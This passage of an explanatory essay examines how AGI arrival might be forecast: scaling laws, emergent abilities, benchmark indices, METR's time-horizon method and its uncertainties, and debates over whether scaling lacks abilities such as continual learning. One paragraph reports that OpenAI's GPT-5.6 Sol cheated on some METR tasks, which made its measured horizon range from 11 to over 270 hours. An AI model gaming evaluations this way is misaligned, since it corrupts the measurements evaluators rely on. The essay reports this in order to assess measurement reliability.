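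A small model called nanochat shows how much these choices matter. It matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, but costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. By the post's guess, cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, more efficient use of the hardware 2.5, and better training text 8. For the same model, the yearly rate is 1.9-fold if cheaper hardware is left out, and 1.3-fold if only learning algorithms are counted.

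The measured saving also depends on the level of performance, as in Christiano's chess comparison, and it is infinite if the old method could never reach that level. Very high estimates of algorithmic progress can therefore be correct, but they can't be applied to easier tasks, or multiplied by the growth in compute on the assumption that the same rate will continue.

Better data also creates a mismatch with the scaling laws, which predict loss. It can raise a model's scores on knowledge tests without making it better at predicting ordinary web text, so a rate of improvement measured on tests may be wrong for loss.

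### A forecast of loss

A forecaster can still combine the growth of inputs with the scaling formula to make a conditional forecast. Suppose they give a 70% chance to developers increasing physical compute another 100-fold within four years, with enough suitable text to match, and an 85% chance to the power law holding over that range. Multiplying the two gives about a 60% chance that the reducible loss will fall by more than half through this route. Better algorithms could lower it further, but the forecaster should add their effect only after deciding which gains the compute figure already includes.

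The same method works much less well for a 10,000-fold increase. The corrected formula predicts that such an increase over Chinchilla would leave a reducible loss of 0.030, but the standard error on E, the floor, is also 0.03. Even if the formula has the right shape, we can't tell from the measurements whether a model that large would be close to the floor or still have plenty of room to improve.

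## From prediction error to completed tasks

Even an accurate forecast of loss doesn't show what work a model will be able to do. A scaling argument for AGI therefore also needs a performance measure that tracks the abilities in the definition of AGI, and a threshold on that measure that would count as AGI.

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Loss can fall smoothly while an ability appears suddenly. If the answer to a sum is 20 tokens long and a model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p²⁰. As p rises from 80% to 90% to 98%, the share of correct answers rises from 1% to 12% to 67%.

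*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On simple arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted continued failure.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the sudden jump in ability. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, the jump became a smooth curve. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image networks by choosing a harsh enough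 scoring rule.

This convincingly explains many jumps, and it suggests forecasting them by extrapolating p and raising it to the 20th power. But small errors in p become large errors in the forecast. A forecaster who expects p to be 95% when it will be 97% predicts that the model will get 36% of the sums right, when it will get 54%. A partly correct answer is also no use to an employer who needs the right total.

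Another difficulty is that a model's answer on a multiple-choice test depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options as well as to the right one. If the right option rises from 20% to 30% while one wrong option rises from 15% to 35%, the model has become better at predicting the right answer but chooses the wrong one. Schaeffer and colleagues identified this in 2024 as a major reason scores are so much harder to predict than loss.

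Average scores over many tests are easier to forecast than scores on individual tests. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), Epoch's David Owen extrapolated scores to ten times the compute. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average of a set of hard BIG-Bench tasks and 18 points for individual tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho, however, found in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) that scores followed a simple scaling law in only 39% of the cases they examined.

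For AGI, individual abilities matter more than the average, because the definition requires virtually all of them. If AGI required 50 abilities and each had an independent 95% chance of arriving by 2035, the chance of having all 50 would be 8%. Real abilities are surely correlated, so the true chance would be higher, but it would still depend mostly on the slowest few.

### Test scores and capability indices

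A test score also has a maximum, so it can measure progress only for a while. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, as the best models come to get nearly everything right. They also warn of contamination, where test questions end up in the training data and raise scores without improving ability.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's collection of research-level mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best model scored about 5% when the set came out in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% about 14 months later, in September 2026. The two scores aren't quite comparable, because Epoch corrected the set in between and cut it from 50 problems to 43, but the increase is far too large for the corrections to explain.

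A forecaster in July 2025 had very little to extrapolate from. A score of 5% on the 50 problems in Tier 4 is two or three correct answers, which is compatible with a wide range of growth rates. The final score is just as uninformative about the future, since a model that could barely solve the set and one that could solve much harder problems would both get close to 100%. No one had shown that a particular score on Tier 4 would amount to AGI, either. Solving the set is strong evidence of mathematical ability but much weaker evidence of other abilities, such as running a sales team.

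The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with saturation by combining many benchmarks. It uses *item-response theory*, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions together. If model m has capability C and benchmark b has difficulty D, the expected score is roughly:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The constant a measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models that took both tests. When one benchmark saturates, harder ones replace it, and the index keeps rising.

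Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the index trades ease of interpretation for breadth. No task or occupation corresponds to a score of 180, so a forecaster can extend the ECI trend but can't get a date for AGI from it unless someone first decides which score would be enough.

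Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*. A statement such as "AI progress has doubled its speed" requires an interval scale, on which one more point always means the same amount of improvement, just as one more degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature. He argues that no measure of AI capability has such a scale. If that is right, benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but claims about acceleration partly depend on the choice of scale, because steady growth on one scale can be exponential growth on another that ranks every model in the same order.

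### How METR measures time horizons

METR's *time horizon* measures AI capability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines the 50% horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It doesn't measure how long the model works. In a shorter summary with the same title (2025), METR explains that task length is a sensible measure because AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the individual steps.

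The first version had about 170 tasks. Some were tiny pieces of software work that took a person 1 to 30 seconds, and the longest took about eight hours. The later version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in 79 families, mostly in software engineering. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR paid people with relevant skills to attempt the same tasks. According to emptysqua.re, a software engineer's blog, they earned extra for speed or success, and failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. Each task typically had about four attempts. For 29% of the tasks in the later version, METR had no usable measurements and relied on an expert's estimate.

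The next step is to run each model on each task several times and fit a curve. If p(t) is a model's chance of completing a task that takes a human t minutes, METR's original method assumes that:

ln[p(t) / (1 − p(t))] = α − β log₂ t

Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by β. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the log-odds are zero, or 2^(α/β) minutes. The 80% horizon is the length at which they equal ln 4, or about 1.39, so it is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 2^(1.39/β).

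This factor is large in practice. METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at about three hours. If the 50% horizon is taken as 16 hours, β is about 0.6, and the same curve gives a 99% horizon of roughly four minutes. The 16-hour figure therefore doesn't mean that someone who would accept only one failure in a hundred can leave the system alone for two working days. METR has far too little data to measure 99% reliability directly, so the four-minute figure is only a rough indication.

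### From sixteen hours to a working year

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of about 196 days for the full series, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The forecaster has to judge which period best predicts future growth, because the data alone can't show this. The period since 2024 is more relevant if a development that year, such as the growth of reinforcement learning, changed the trend, but it includes fewer models and is more sensitive to a temporary burst of progress.

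A working year is about 2,000 hours. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 is a factor of 125, or about seven doublings. These are the waits for that and some other horizons, with the four-month doubling time that several groups estimated in 2026 included for comparison:

| Target horizon (50% success) | Doublings from 16 hours | Wait at 89 days | Wait at 4 months | Wait at 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
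| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 0.8 years | 1.1 years | 1.8 years |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 3.7 years |
| Ten working years | 10.3 | 2.5 years | 3.4 years | 5.5 years |
| A hundred working years | 13.6 | 3.3 years | 4.5 years | 7.3 years |

METR published the Mythos figure in May 2026, so a one-year horizon would arrive in early 2028 at the fast rate and early 2030 at the slow one. Requiring 80% success moves these dates to about August 2028 and May 2031, because the horizon then starts at only three hours. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports that METR originally projected a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. At either rate, the one-month horizon would now arrive earlier, in 2027 or 2028.

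None of these is a date for AGI, because the calculation needs a target horizon and the measurements don't provide one. A person who spends a year on a project learns about it along the way, finds out what the client wants and changes the plan, whereas METR's tasks come with complete instructions. An AI with a one-year horizon on such tasks might still be unable to do a year of ordinary office work. On the other hand, a company might get a year of work from a system with a much shorter horizon by splitting the project into pieces and checking each one. In 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* criticized people for treating the study as confirmation of AGI within five years, when it was mainly evidence against the most aggressive forecasts of the time.

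### How reliable the starting value is

A horizon of 16 hours is close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take humans that long. If the estimate depended on those five alone, succeeding at three instead of two would raise the horizon by a factor of about 2.6 at the β calculated for Mythos. Shorter tasks help to determine the curve, but only if its shape holds at lengths where there are almost no tasks to check it against. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That is a range of 3.7 doublings, or 11 months of progress at the fast rate and two years at the slow one.

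Cheating makes the estimates even less certain. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model had cheated. The horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success is clearly wrong for most purposes, but counting it as failure may be too harsh, since the model could perhaps have solved some of those tasks honestly.

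The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without treating them as exact. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, since the people who gave up would presumably have needed longer than those who finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, as expected, since an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the growth rate.

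An error that differs between short and long tasks would change the estimated growth rate. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short by ordinary standards, and horizons have grown faster than the chart implies. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem with the scale. They converted human time into difficulty for AI using a flexible curve, shared by all 26 AI models in their data, instead of the straight line in METR's formula. The curve gave better predictions on tasks left out of the fitting. It is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. So going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

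GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour in early 2025, so the models released between them crossed the flat stretch. Some of the fast growth since 2024 may therefore have been unusually easy, which weakens the case for assuming that the next seven doublings will take 89 days each. The flat stretch doesn't explain the growth from one hour to 16 hours, however, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

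### The AI Futures Project's model

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". To forecast from this measure, the group's model first relates the time horizon to effective compute. The forecaster must then choose the time horizon at which AI would count as an Automated Coder, which determines how much effective compute that milestone requires. When developers reach that level depends on the growth of compute and the pace of research.

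The forecaster chooses the threshold by judgment. Raising it from one working year to a hundred delays the milestone by 1.6 years if the doubling time stays at 89 days, and by 3.6 years if it stays at 196 days. The forecaster has to allow for the difference between METR's tidy tasks and the work of real engineers, and a higher threshold is one way to do so.

Like Davidson's takeoff model, this one lets AI speed up the research that improves it. But coding is only part of that research. Researchers also need *research taste*, the ability to choose experiments worth running, and computers to run them on. If AI did half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the research as a whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast. The model therefore treats the automation of research taste as a later stage.

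An earlier version, published with *AI 2027*, made time horizons grow faster than exponentially in some of its simulations, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. The blogger titotal objected to this in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). If the first doubling takes four months, all the doublings together take 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then whatever its starting value. The starting measurement therefore hardly affected the forecast, although it looked like the evidence behind it. On such a curve, a model with a horizon of one minute reaches a working year only about a year later than a model that starts at 16 hours. With a constant four-month doubling time, the difference would be more than three years.

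The forecasters had an argument for some curve of this kind. An AI that can do everything a person can will succeed at tasks of any length about as often as a person, so its horizon on this scale has no limit. A horizon with a constant doubling time always stays finite, so doublings must speed up at some point before AGI. That is a fair reason to expect some speeding up, but it doesn't establish when it starts or that the figure is 10%. The group has since replaced the model, and the newer version still allows later doublings to be easier.

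### AI that speeds up AI research

METR's report on Anthropic gave outsiders their first independent estimate of this feedback. According to the Indian Express, the main result was that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate of the acceleration was a factor of about two, though anything from 1.3 to 3 wouldn't have surprised it. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that Anthropic would have sped up by only about a fifth without AI's help.

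Mowshowitz quotes Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project saying that his median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Lifland thinks the acceleration is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo had put the chance of trends speeding up as they have at only about 4%.

Whether the feedback leads to superintelligence within a couple of years depends on how much further progress it takes to double the speed again, and one observed doubling is not enough to determine that. Suppose Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, and its speed doubles with every two years' worth of progress at the old rate. The next doubling takes about nine months, the one after it about four, and the next about two. The total never exceeds a year and a half, however many doublings there are. If each doubling instead requires twice as much progress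 as the last, every doubling takes about nine months, so progress keeps accelerating but the doublings don't get shorter.

METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It also acknowledged that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. Employees' estimates were far higher, at up to 12 times their normal productivity, but they came from informal polls. METR considered them very weak evidence, partly because a faster researcher doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

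In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the acceleration was a single jump with Mythos, with no change in the rate before or after it. A single jump would be a much weaker reason to expect compounding. The unreleased models make this argument hard to defend, but outsiders can't examine them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who thinks the report "is missing too much", and notes that even Cotra, who finds it alarming, wants far more and better evidence.

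People also disagree about what caused the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. These claims can both be partly true, since a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without growing its training runs any faster. But to the extent that Imas and Garicano are right, the acceleration depends on budgets that can't keep growing at this pace.

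### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR released new results on 20 November 2026. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse where success requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

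This bears on the premise that measured performance tracks the abilities that define AGI. Reinforcement learning and benchmarks both work best when a program can check the answer, so tasks that are easy to include in METR's suite are also easy to train on. The trend measured on such tasks is therefore probably ahead of the trend for other work. Designing an evaluation is also close to what an AI researcher does, so the failure counts especially against the shortest forecasts. But it is only one task, and models have gone from complete failure to success on other tests within about a year.

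In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares the trend with data from inside AI companies. He calculates that the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, is about 16 minutes for real research tasks at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Among the models METR tested, the 80% horizon doubled with every five ECI points. Extending that relation to current models gives horizons 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario overshoots by a factor of more than 100.

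Part of this gap was expected. METR times people with general skills who are new to the task, and a specialist in a company's own code might be up to ten times as fast. *AI 2027* had also said that task times on benchmarks and in real work could differ a great deal, as Naam acknowledges. A constant gap would only postpone the forecast dates. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 1.2 years at 89 days each, or 2.7 years at 196 days each.

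Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* allows a rough check. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate of its agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's formula to the middle of each range gives these horizons:

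| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's benchmark, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. A fit to two points can't be precise, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data, but it is plausible that agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Success rates also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

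So Naam is probably right that reliable autonomous work is improving slowly at OpenAI, but he would be wrong to conclude that capabilities in general are improving slowly. Which horizon matters depends on how much harm a failure does. A company that can easily check an agent's work and run it again gains a lot from a rising 50% horizon. If AGI is defined as matching professionals at their jobs, the relevant measure is closer to the 80% horizon, or one with an even higher success rate, and on these data AGI in that sense is much further away.

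## Whether scaling leaves out a necessary ability

AI agents that fail at long research tasks may only need more of the training they already get. Or they may lack an ability that no amount of that training would produce, in which case the last premise of the scaling argument is false. Critics have proposed several candidates, including creativity, learning on the job and learning from a few examples.

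In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who write about the risks of AI, debate this premise. Demski's initial estimate was a roughly 50% chance of "fast unbounded recursively self-improving general intelligence" by 2029. Benson-Tilsen put the chance that work by companies like OpenAI would lead to AGI by 2030 at less than 4%. By AGI he means AI that can come up with its own ideas, as people do, and changes the world through what it works out. An AI could do most office jobs without meeting either Demski's or Benson-Tilsen's description.

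### The step from new tasks to novel ones

Benson-Tilsen thinks people who confidently expect AGI soon are reasoning roughly like this:

1. AI systems keep succeeding at tasks they couldn't do before.
2. They may still do much worse at truly novel or creative tasks.
3. Current research will therefore soon produce systems that succeed at truly novel tasks.

The conclusion needs another premise, and he asks which one people have in mind. They might think that the tasks AI can do have been getting steadily more novel, and that this trend will continue. Or they might think that AI doesn't need to be creative, because it will help human researchers find whatever is missing. These claims need different evidence, and he complains that people rarely say which one they are relying on.

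An example from physics shows what Benson-Tilsen thinks is missing. *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, published by Asimov Press, describes how James Clerk Maxwell replaced a patchwork of laws about electricity and magnetism with four equations, which also implied that unknown kinds of waves existed. A system trained on the measurements of the time might have predicted them perfectly without leading anyone to radio. But an idea doesn't have to be new to the world to meet Benson-Tilsen's standard. He thinks children form the concept of a chair largely by themselves and then attach the word to it, while language models mostly copy the concept from text.

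His own argument has five steps:

1. General intelligence probably requires several ideas about algorithms.
2. A computer doesn't contain those ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge.
3. We have no strong evidence that researchers already know all or most of them.
4. We should therefore be fairly uninformed about when AGI will arrive, with some adjustment toward earlier dates.
5. An uninformed forecaster spreads belief over a long period, so AGI is probably a long way off.

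For the first step, he points to evolution, which selected changes to the brain by their effects over whole lifetimes. It could favor a change that improved thinking only after 20 years. AI training mostly rewards success on short tasks, so he expects it to miss much of what evolution produced.

For the third step, Demski argues that when a language model does something impressive, people take it as evidence that the model is more intelligent than they thought, but overlook that it is also evidence that the task needs less intelligence than they thought. A person who can explain category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, can usually apply it to new cases. Demski found that language models explained it without any flaw he could see, but made basic mistakes when he asked for a slightly unusual application. He admits he had expected machines that converse this fluently to understand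 much more.

The last step is the weakest. Demski objects that the same reasoning would make every bridge a long way off, even with engineers working on it. Benson-Tilsen answers that engineers make a bridge more likely, but that nobody can predict its completion to within a few years without knowing what the first bridge requires. That is a good argument against confidently predicting an early date for AGI, but it doesn't establish a late one, because the date depends on how many ideas are missing.

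An earlier essay by Benson-Tilsen, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, suggests modeling the wait with a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes how long it takes for a given number of events to happen one after another, if they arrive at random at a constant average rate. Suppose researchers find one idea of the required kind every eight years on average:

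| Missing ideas | Chance of finding all of them within 10 years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 71% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 13% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 5 | 1% |

A forecaster who thinks AGI needs one to five missing ideas, with each number equally likely, gets a 25% chance of AGI within ten years. Widening the range to one to ten lowers the chance to 12%, though a forecaster could call either range uninformed.

In that essay, Benson-Tilsen gives a 3–10% probability of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years and a median of about 2075. That probability is close to what Davidson's method gives someone who knows only how long people have been trying to build AGI. Benson-Tilsen thinks language models should shorten forecasts somewhat, but his numbers allow only a small adjustment.

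### Demski's case for an early date

Demski's answer can also be written as an argument with premises:

1. Developers have already changed their training methods in ways that raised the limit on what models could do.
2. They can keep trying further changes, because a failed attempt costs them little.
3. AI only has to get good at the work that speeds up AI research, and can catch up on other abilities later.
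4. AI that can make major research advances by itself therefore has a substantial chance of arriving before 2030.

A model that only imitates text can do, at best, what people can write many examples of. Training on human ratings, which developers added for ChatGPT in 2022, raises this limit to what people can recognize as a good answer. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which produced the reasoning models of 2024, raises it to whatever we can test, including performance far above the human level. Demski imagines future methods approaching the *deductive closure* of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from combining what people already know. He thinks a system that got there would be dangerous even if it never had a deeply original idea.

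Someone at a live discussion between the two compared this to whack-a-mole. Demski can suggest a fix for each shortcoming that critics name, but he should expect others that nobody has named yet. He replies that AI developers can keep trying after each failure, for as long as they like. This is a good reason to expect success eventually, but retries take time. By his own count, a major change in training has come about once every two years, which leaves room for only one or two more before AI would have to start speeding up the research substantially.

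The third premise is more controversial. Benson-Tilsen agrees that AI can speed up the relevant research, but doubts that it will more than double the pace. He thinks most researchers never have the kind of idea that is missing, and that companies aren't looking for such ideas anyway, so working three times as fast on the wrong problem wouldn't help. Demski thinks AI research has been slowed mainly by the time it takes to turn ideas into working programs. He says a professor's vision for a new kind of AI might take several generations of students 30 years to build, and asks what would happen if that fell to a few weeks.

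Much of this question depends on whether the necessary ideas are already in old papers. If they are, researchers could find them quickly once programming takes little effort, but easier programming would help much less if nobody has had the ideas yet. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed doesn't show which is true, because it mostly measures improvement at tasks the company already trains for.

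In *Views on when AGI comes*, Benson-Tilsen applies a similar objection to an argument by Carl Shulman. Shulman says the yearly chance of AGI is unusually high now because developers are moving through the possible amounts of compute so quickly. Benson-Tilsen accepts this if developers are increasing every necessary input at that rate. But he thinks original thought about the nature of intelligence is also necessary, and that it has grown much more slowly.

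Demski partly agrees. He expected the largest training runs to use about 568 times as much compute by July 2030, but put the chance of superintelligence by then at no more than 10% if nothing else changed. His overall estimate at the end of the exchange was about 30%, down from 50%, so at least two-thirds of it depends on new methods. Both think scaling alone will probably not be enough by 2030, and they disagree mainly about how soon researchers will find the missing methods.

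### Learning from less data

People learn language from far less text than models do. If models can't learn as efficiently, they may struggle wherever examples are scarce, as they usually are at the edge of a field. Demski once thought this problem was fundamental, but changed his mind because of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on about as much language as a person hears or reads. By adjusting their models' design and training on the same text more times, entrants reached the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

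Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed because GPT-2 is far worse than current models. Demski replied that the contestants had small budgets, and that his earlier view implied even GPT-2's level was unattainable. The result is good evidence against that view, but no contestant achieved the much larger improvement from GPT-2's level to a current model's on the same amount of text.

One critic who emphasizes data efficiency puts the chance of AGI arriving within about seven years at less than 0.1%. The critic's definition is demanding, since AI must learn from as few examples as people do and be as reliable, adaptable and creative as they are, but 0.1% is still extremely low. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and 70 years of failure, Davidson's formula gives 1.9% for the next seven years. Lowering that to 0.1% requires evidence about 19 times as likely if AGI won't arrive in that time as if it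 will. The weaknesses of today's models might count that strongly against today's methods, but they are much weaker evidence about what researchers will invent in seven years. Another participant in the same discussion, who also doubts that language models will scale to AGI, would have accepted "below 20%".

### Learning after training

A deployed language model can use its *context*, the text it is currently working with, but its parameters, or *weights*, normally stay fixed. Many people therefore say the missing ability is *continual learning*, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills.

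*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, argues that people underestimate this problem when they treat it as one of memory. A better notebook can't replace the 20 years a 15-year-old would need to become an expert. Byrnes imagines a group of human geniuses sealed in a data center for the equivalent of 100 years, who come out with entirely new sciences. He doesn't think language models with fixed weights could do this, because he doubts they could even understand and extend a radically new field from a textbook in their context.

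Byrnes mainly argues that a network with frozen weights can't imitate a long course of learning. Suppose a network like a language model is trained to predict another program's moves as that program learns the video game Breakout over a million rounds of practice. Developers then freeze the network's weights and have it play. It may copy a beginner or an expert well, but to copy the process of learning, it would have to reproduce a million updates to the other program's weights without changing its own. Byrnes accepts that a network can imitate a few updates in its context, but not millions.

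This argument is convincing about imitation with fixed weights, but it doesn't show that language models can't become AGI, and Byrnes explicitly says readers shouldn't draw that conclusion. Developers can also change the weights. A commenter pointed to February 2026 work by the company Sakana, in which a second network quickly generates adjustments to a language model's weights from new documents. Byrnes replied that this wasn't what he meant by "real" continual learning, because it adds information without building new ways of understanding. Another commenter complained that he had narrowed the term without justifying it. His standard is reasonable for AGI, but it will be hard to tell exactly when a system meets it.

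Forecasts about continual learning have the same problem. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" and didn't expect a solution within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought the problem might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Patel and Douglas disagree, but at the end of 2026 both could look at the same system and claim to have been right.

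### Different designs

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the problem is what language models predict. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes his alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A language model predicts the next piece of text itself. JEPA compresses data into a more abstract form that leaves out unnecessary detail, then makes its predictions in that form. For example, when predicting where a car will go, it could ignore the leaves moving on the trees behind the car.

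This would plausibly use data and compute better. But to show that language models can't reach AGI, LeCun would also need to show that their inefficiency limits what they can learn. Frontier models have already had to build complex internal representations of language to predict it as well as they do. If their design is only inefficient, more compute might make up for it.

Byrnes proposes a more radical alternative. *Foom & Doom 1* takes the human brain as proof that a much more powerful kind of learning algorithm exists, and predicts that AI based on one would need "frighteningly little training compute". If he is right, developers may already have enough compute, and AGI could arrive soon after someone finds the algorithm. Trends in compute would then be of very little use for predicting the date.

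A common objection is that somebody would already have found such a profitable algorithm. Byrnes concedes that breakthroughs of this size rarely go undiscovered for years, but he offers exceptions such as Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. These examples show that people can overlook a simple idea, but not that a simple idea can quickly produce AGI. As one commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* observes, a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but getting them to work still took many years of research.

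### How long a new paradigm would take

Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that AGI need not be far away even if language models can't become AGI. The Transformer design dates from 2017, and modern deep learning from about 2010. He estimates the wait for another advance as large as each of these with *Lindy's law*, which works like Gott's argument. If the last such advance came T years ago, the chance of waiting more than t further years is T/(T + t).

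With T = 9, the median wait for something as important as the Transformer is nine years, and there is a 25% chance that it comes within three. For something as important as deep learning, T is 16, so the median wait is 16 years, and there is a 25% chance that it comes within about five. Even someone who is sure that AGI needs another idea this important should therefore give that idea a 25% chance of arriving by around 2030.

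The rule is crude. In 1976, nine years after an advance that Alexander dates to 1967, it would also have given a 25% chance of another landmark within three years. The next one on his list came in 2010, 34 years later. The rule gave a wait at least that long a 21% chance, almost as high as the chance of a landmark within three years, so the long wait doesn't refute it.

A new paradigm must also supply the missing ability. If only one in three advances of this size would do so, a 25% chance of an advance becomes about an 8% chance of the ability. If AGI needs two or three such advances in a row, the wait is longer still. Alexander argues that a new idea need not take years to become useful, because most of the five years between the Transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and the data centers now exist.

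He also argues that companies have little reason to replace language models while the models keep improving with scale. If the improvement stops, he says, companies will try the alternatives researchers already have, and progress will continue from about the same level. The best forecast would therefore extend the current trend, whether or not language models can reach AGI.

Benson-Tilsen accepts part of this. He compares language models to carriages pulled by one horse, then two, four and eight. Vehicles kept getting more powerful, but only because people invented engines, so he expects measured progress to continue through new ideas. But Alexander's argument requires companies to notice when they need a new idea. If models keep improving on every test that companies care about while remaining unoriginal, companies will see no obvious reason to change course. Byrnes expects a new kind of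 AI to go from nearly useless to superhuman with little in between, so its progress wouldn't continue from the level language models had reached. A commenter replies that developers could combine the new approach with language models, which would make the transition smoother.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is also betting on a new architecture, one that would be as big an improvement as Transformers were. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, quotes him in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* and takes the remark as a sign that insiders are losing faith in scaling. But Altman suggested using AI to look for the breakthrough, which is close to Demski's reason for expecting AGI soon.

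### Unfamiliar games

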